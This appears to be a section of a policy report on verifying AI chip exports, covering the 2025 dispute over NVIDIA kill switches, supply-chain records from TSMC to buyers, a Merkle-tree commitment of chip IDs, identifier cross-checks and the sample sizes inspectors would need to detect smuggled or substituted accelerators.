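Chinese authorities objected to chip tracking before Fleet Intelligence existed. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20, a Hopper GPU made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted statement doesn't name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

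NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported. It argued that a secret way to control a chip would also give hackers a way in. When it announced Fleet Intelligence that December, NVIDIA repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, and stressed that customers would install the software themselves.

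The public evidence supports NVIDIA's denial on the narrow question of what is in the chip. A GPU can't answer a challenge if its owner disconnects the server, and it keeps working even if NVIDIA revokes its certificate. But NVIDIA doesn't publish all of its firmware, so a Chinese customer can't fully confirm the denial.

Beijing has a stronger case against mandatory reporting, which requires no hidden feature. "Non-US" neoclouds would seem to include Chinese ones, and Fleet Intelligence would give an American company regular data on how many GPUs they have and how heavily they use them. BIS could see at least some of that data in an audit. A Chinese provider could reasonably refuse to install the agent even if its code was harmless.

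In the United States, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go beyond reporting and require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The license would be checked before the chip could connect. Depending on the design, withdrawing the license could amount to a remote shutdown. Beijing alleged in 2025 that NVIDIA's chips could be shut down remotely, and NVIDIA said its chips should not have that capability.

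## Records that link a chip to a board, a server and an owner

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that even after reading an accelerator's serial number correctly, inspectors can confirm that it is supposed to be at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Without one, they can notice only crude discrepancies, such as a buyer whose building is too small for the chips it bought.

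No public record tracks an accelerator from the factory to its current owner. Each company along the way keeps part of the history for its own purposes, so an investigator would have to combine their records.

### One GPU's path from the wafer to the buyer

For most AI accelerators, the records start at TSMC. According to TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management*, the company traces each die to its position on the wafer and generates a unique two-dimensional barcode for each package. Engineers can look up the barcode to see the package's process history, materials and yield, which TSMC calls a "product resume". TSMC's patent *Die-tracing in integrated circuit manufacturing and packaging* (Zuo, Chang and Wang, 2016) describes a database that links a die's wafer and location to an ID on the package. Neither source mentions the ECID or how long TSMC keeps the records.

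Test equipment usually burns in the ECID while the die is still part of the wafer. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* describes the general practice of reading a die's ID at this stage and storing it with the die's position. TSMC may not do this testing itself. DIGITIMES reported in August 2025 that TSMC was outsourcing more of its testing to its affiliate Xintec. KYEC, an independent Taiwanese company, tests AI GPUs both on the wafer and after packaging, and can probe about 350,000 wafers a month. A testing company like KYEC could hold the only direct record of which number went into which die.

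Next, a packaging plant joins the dies into one package. TSMC does this itself for many AI chips, but finished wafers often go to an outside firm such as ASE (AMD, 2025). UTAC's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Semiconductors* (2023) describes how one such firm tracks the dies in car chips. The firm engraves a barcode on the base that will carry the dies. As a machine places each die, the plant's servers store its position on the wafer and its position on the base together. For a Blackwell Ultra GPU, the packaging record would have to link two compute dies to one package.

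A contractor then mounts the package on a module, which gets a board serial number. NVIDIA presumably records which package went onto which board, but it hasn't published how. This is the most important gap in the public evidence, because the record would connect the numbers in the silicon to the number on the label. NVIDIA also runs a public web service that supplies device certificates. These help an outsider verify a key, but they don't show who bought the GPU.

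The server maker installs the modules and can record their serial numbers under the chassis number. Lenovo, for example, lets owners look up a rack's parts by the rack's serial number. What later records show depends on how the server is sold. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 annual report lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers. Avellar and Grunewald write that distributors usually sell to resellers, many of them small firms around the world. NVIDIA may therefore know which module it sold but not who has it.

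When a server leaves the United States, the exporter files the shipment details electronically, and the public can't see them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's records list quantities and end users, but they show total shipments rather than what a site holds today. US rules don't generally require buyers to keep inventory logs, but data centers that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

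| Step | What the record should link | Who holds it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | Lot, wafer and die position | TSMC | TSMC describes it |
| Wafer test | Die position and ECID | TSMC or a test company | General practice; inferred for NVIDIA's GPUs |
| Packaging | Dies and package barcode | TSMC or a packaging company | TSMC describes it |
| Module assembly | Package, board serial number and device key | NVIDIA and its contractors | Inferred |
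| Server assembly | Board and chassis serial numbers | Server maker | Lenovo's parts lists; otherwise inferred |
| Export | Quantity, buyer and destination | Exporter and US government | US export rules |
| Use | Server, location and current owner | Buyer | Required of approved data centers; otherwise up to the buyer |

The early records can describe a chip accurately and still name the wrong buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC could have traced each die to its place on a wafer, but its order records would still have named a front company instead of Huawei.

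### How repairs, returns and scrapping break the links

The records go out of date as staff replace failed accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or roughly five GPUs. At that rate, a registry of 10 million accelerators would have to record 45,000 replacements a year. The estimate comes from a handful of failures at one center, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

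Replacing a module breaks the link between the board and the server. The server maker's parts list will still show the old module unless a technician reports the change. If a repair shop then moves the working GPU to a new board, it also breaks the link between the die and the board serial number. The repaired module might go to a different customer as a spare, which would make the ownership record wrong too.

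A dishonest owner can easily report working accelerators as scrapped, sell them and ask the registry to close their entries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning for AI chips, much like the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. An inspector would have to see the compute dies destroyed, because a GPU from a ruined board could be mounted on another board.

A cheat can also benefit from leaving a dead module in the rack, because it has a genuine label and the owner has a plausible excuse for its failure to answer a challenge. An inspector can at least compare the number of dead modules with normal failure rates. If a site reported 5 percent of its accelerators dead within a year, that would be about eleven times the rate at the supercomputing center and would justify taking a few of the dead modules to a laboratory.

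### Joining the records without a central database

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would log each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers from manufacture onward. Companies have strong commercial reasons to resist such a database. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), commenting on a draft traceability framework from the US standards agency NIST, warned that someone could use bulk queries to map a company's sales, suppliers and customers. It wanted a voluntary system that stores only links to data that each company would continue to control.

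NIST finished its traceability framework in 2026. *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* says suppliers can use it to verify products without sharing trade secrets. According to NIST, the framework doesn't need a central repository. Each company keeps its own records and links them to earlier ones. For example, a contractor that assembles a module could create an "assemble" record that links to the GPU's "make" record. A NIST presentation (2024) shows that the link includes a hash of the earlier record, so if someone later edits that record, its hash will no longer match.

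This design protects business secrets but makes some kinds of fraud harder to find. Somebody has to compare all the reports to discover that two owners have reported the same serial number. A government using linked records would therefore still need permission to make bulk queries, or a trusted body to make them on its behalf.

Companies could also sign each chip's ECID when they hand the chip over, as Zhang and Guin proposed in 2019 for every company in the supply chain (cited by Cankaya). If a smuggler refused to sign, the last signature would identify the company that has to explain where the chip went. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would make the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give every seller a reason to check its customers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US rules, NVIDIA and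 the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

### A fingerprint of TSMC's list

Cankaya proposes that TSMC protect the start of the chain by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs while keeping the list secret. Otherwise, an employee working with smugglers could delete or change entries in the production database without anyone outside TSMC noticing. Cankaya points out that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, who had allegedly photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. The case involved copying secrets rather than altering records, but it suggests that insiders can get around the company's controls.

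The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree, which reduces a list of any length to one short hash. Suppose TSMC has made four chips with the IDs *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and *H* is a hash function.

1. TSMC hashes each ID to get *a* = *H*(*A*), *b* = *H*(*B*), *c* = *H*(*C*) and *d* = *H*(*D*).
2. It hashes these in pairs to get *p* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *q* = *H*(*c*, *d*).
3. It hashes the two results to get the root, *r* = *H*(*p*, *q*), and publishes only *r*.

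If someone later changes *B*, then *b*, *p* and *r* all change, and the new root doesn't match the published one. In practice, nobody can find a different list with the same root.

TSMC can also prove that one chip is on the list without revealing the others. For chip *C*, it supplies *d* and *p*. An inspector who has read *C* from the chip calculates *c*, then *q*, then *r*, and compares *r* with the published root.

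The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of chips adds one level. A list of 10 million chips needs 24 levels, because 23 can hold only about 8.4 million. The proof therefore contains 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total. The full list would take up about 120 megabytes if each ID had 96 bits.

The basic design would reveal slightly more than TSMC might want. The proof for *C* includes *d*, the hash of another chip's ID, so TSMC would have to include a random value in each hash to prevent others from guessing the ID. The length of a proof also reveals the approximate size of the list, which TSMC could hide by adding blank entries.

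TSMC would publish a new root with each batch of chips. Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates, already uses Merkle trees in this way. Its logs can also prove that a new tree still contains everything in the old one. TSMC would need to provide the same kind of proof, or it could drop old entries without alerting inspectors who had only the latest root.

### What TSMC's commitment could and couldn't prove

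Cankaya infers that TSMC has a list of chip IDs but hasn't seen one. TSMC's account of its die tracing makes the inference much stronger. The tracing records contain the facts that make up an ECID, so TSMC could probably reconstruct most IDs even if it had never stored them as a list. Before publishing a root, TSMC should test this by comparing the reconstructed IDs with readings from a few hundred finished accelerators, because a systematic error would make genuine chips look unregistered.

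A list from TSMC alone would also be incomplete. CSIS puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at more than 90 percent as of 2023, but Ansari also names Samsung and Intel as leading makers of advanced chips. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes AI chips for Huawei. Any treaty that included China would need a commitment from SMIC, and other governments would have to decide whether to trust that commitment.

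The most serious limit is that a commitment can't be used to detect chips that TSMC left off the list. If TSMC made 10 million chips and listed 9.9 million, every proof would still work, but 100,000 chips would have no entry. Cankaya considers this threat contrived, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That argument is persuasive for chips already made but less so for future batches, since a working registry would make unlisted chips more valuable.

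*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that smugglers would find it very hard to build a factory that could make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. An existing factory could make them much more easily by running an unrecorded batch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes random inspections of production lines, in which inspectors could compare the number of wafers processed with the number of chips added to the list. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects chipmaking well enough against interference.

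The commitment would still be useful if an unlisted chip turned up, because TSMC couldn't add the chip to an old list afterward. TSMC also couldn't deny having listed a chip if an inspector held a valid proof for it. However, the proof covers only the ID, not the device that reports it.

### Comparing identifiers with one another

An inspector can detect more fraud by checking several identifiers on the same accelerator. Suppose the registry links board serial number 1001 to device key *K*₁. The inspector finds 1001 on the label, but the GPU signs its response with *K*₂. If the registry lists *K*₂ under board 1002 at a site in another country, the inspector has two sites to investigate. If *K*₂ isn't in the registry, the GPU is unregistered.

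| What the inspector finds | Possible fraud | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| One ID at two sites | Someone copied the ID | The accelerator moved between the readings |
| A board serial number with the wrong die | Someone rewrote the number or replaced the GPU | A repair shop moved the GPU to a new board |
| A label that disagrees with the signed answer | Someone moved the label or relayed the challenge | A technician queried the wrong slot |

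A registry can make these comparisons only if someone has recorded, preferably at the factory, which identifiers belong together. For NVIDIA's GPUs, that means pairing each board serial number with either the public device key or the universal entity ID, which the IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* calls "effectively a serial number".

Duplicates are easy to miss in small samples. Suppose someone copies the IDs of 100 accelerators to devices at another site, and inspectors check a random tenth of the devices at each site. The chance that they check both devices that share a given ID is 1 percent. Their chance of finding at least one of the 100 duplicates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A registry that received electronic reports from every device at both sites would find all 100.

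An operator could pass every comparison in the table by carefully relaying answers from the matching GPU abroad, because those answers would agree with the label in the declared building. So the inspector also needs some assurance that the answers came from the machine in the room.

### How many accelerators to check

Inspectors don't have to check every accelerator to find large-scale substitution. If *f* is the share of fakes and the inspector checks *n* accelerators at random, the probability of finding at least one fake is

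1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *f*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* items checked are genuine. If 5 percent are fake, the chance that 59 checks include at least one fake is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95.2 percent. With 58 checks, it is just under 95 percent.

| Share of fakes | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks required hardly depends on the size of the site. Fifty-nine are enough to detect 5 percent substitution among 1,000 accelerators or among 100,000. But 5 percent of 100,000 is 5,000 accelerators, so a large owner can substitute many more with the same chance of being caught. Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion because a data center for training the most advanced AI models needs so many chips. That holds if smugglers take the chips from a few owners, but not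 if they take a few from each of hundreds of owners.

The formula also assumes that the owner replaces accelerators one at a time. An owner who swaps whole servers creates fakes in groups of eight, so checking all eight modules in one server gives little more information than checking one. The inspector should choose 59 servers at random, not 59 modules from the nearest eight machines.

Above all, the check must recognize a fake. If it detects each fake with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. With 5 percent fakes and *d* = 0.5, an inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. If the inspector reads only stickers and the forger has copied them well, *d* is close to zero and no practical sample is large enough. That would explain how an audit in the Super Micro case could record 2,107 servers without exposing the alleged replicas. Avellar and Grunewald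 suggest screening equipment by serial number, then confirming with a signed answer from a powered-on chip.

Some genuine accelerators will fail the check too. If 1 percent are broken or switched off, a sample of 59 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector therefore needs a way to investigate each failure, such as testing the module in another server, before accusing anyone.

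### What access the checks require

The inspector has to choose the sample, and the owner shouldn't learn which machines are in it until it is too late to prepare them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for detecting tampering, in which inspectors name random chips by their unique identifiers and the operator provides access to them. Choosing chips this way requires a complete inventory before the visit.

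For each electronic check, the inspector needs a working server, permission to send its GPU a fresh challenge, and a trusted laptop to verify the answer. To keep the challenge from being relayed to another machine, the inspector should also disconnect the server from every network except the link to the laptop, which may interrupt the customer's work. An H100 running with confidential computing off would probably also need a reset. Accelerators in storage need a test server and enough power to run it.

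BIS could avoid some of these demands by having owners send their accelerators to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those accelerators to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring an accelerator back from another country in time. Staff would need secure storage and training to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers, and BIS could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock.

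Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add little to the replacements that data centers already make, but that depends on the sample size. At the supercomputing center's rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, so asking it to return 59 at once would more than double the number it replaces that year.
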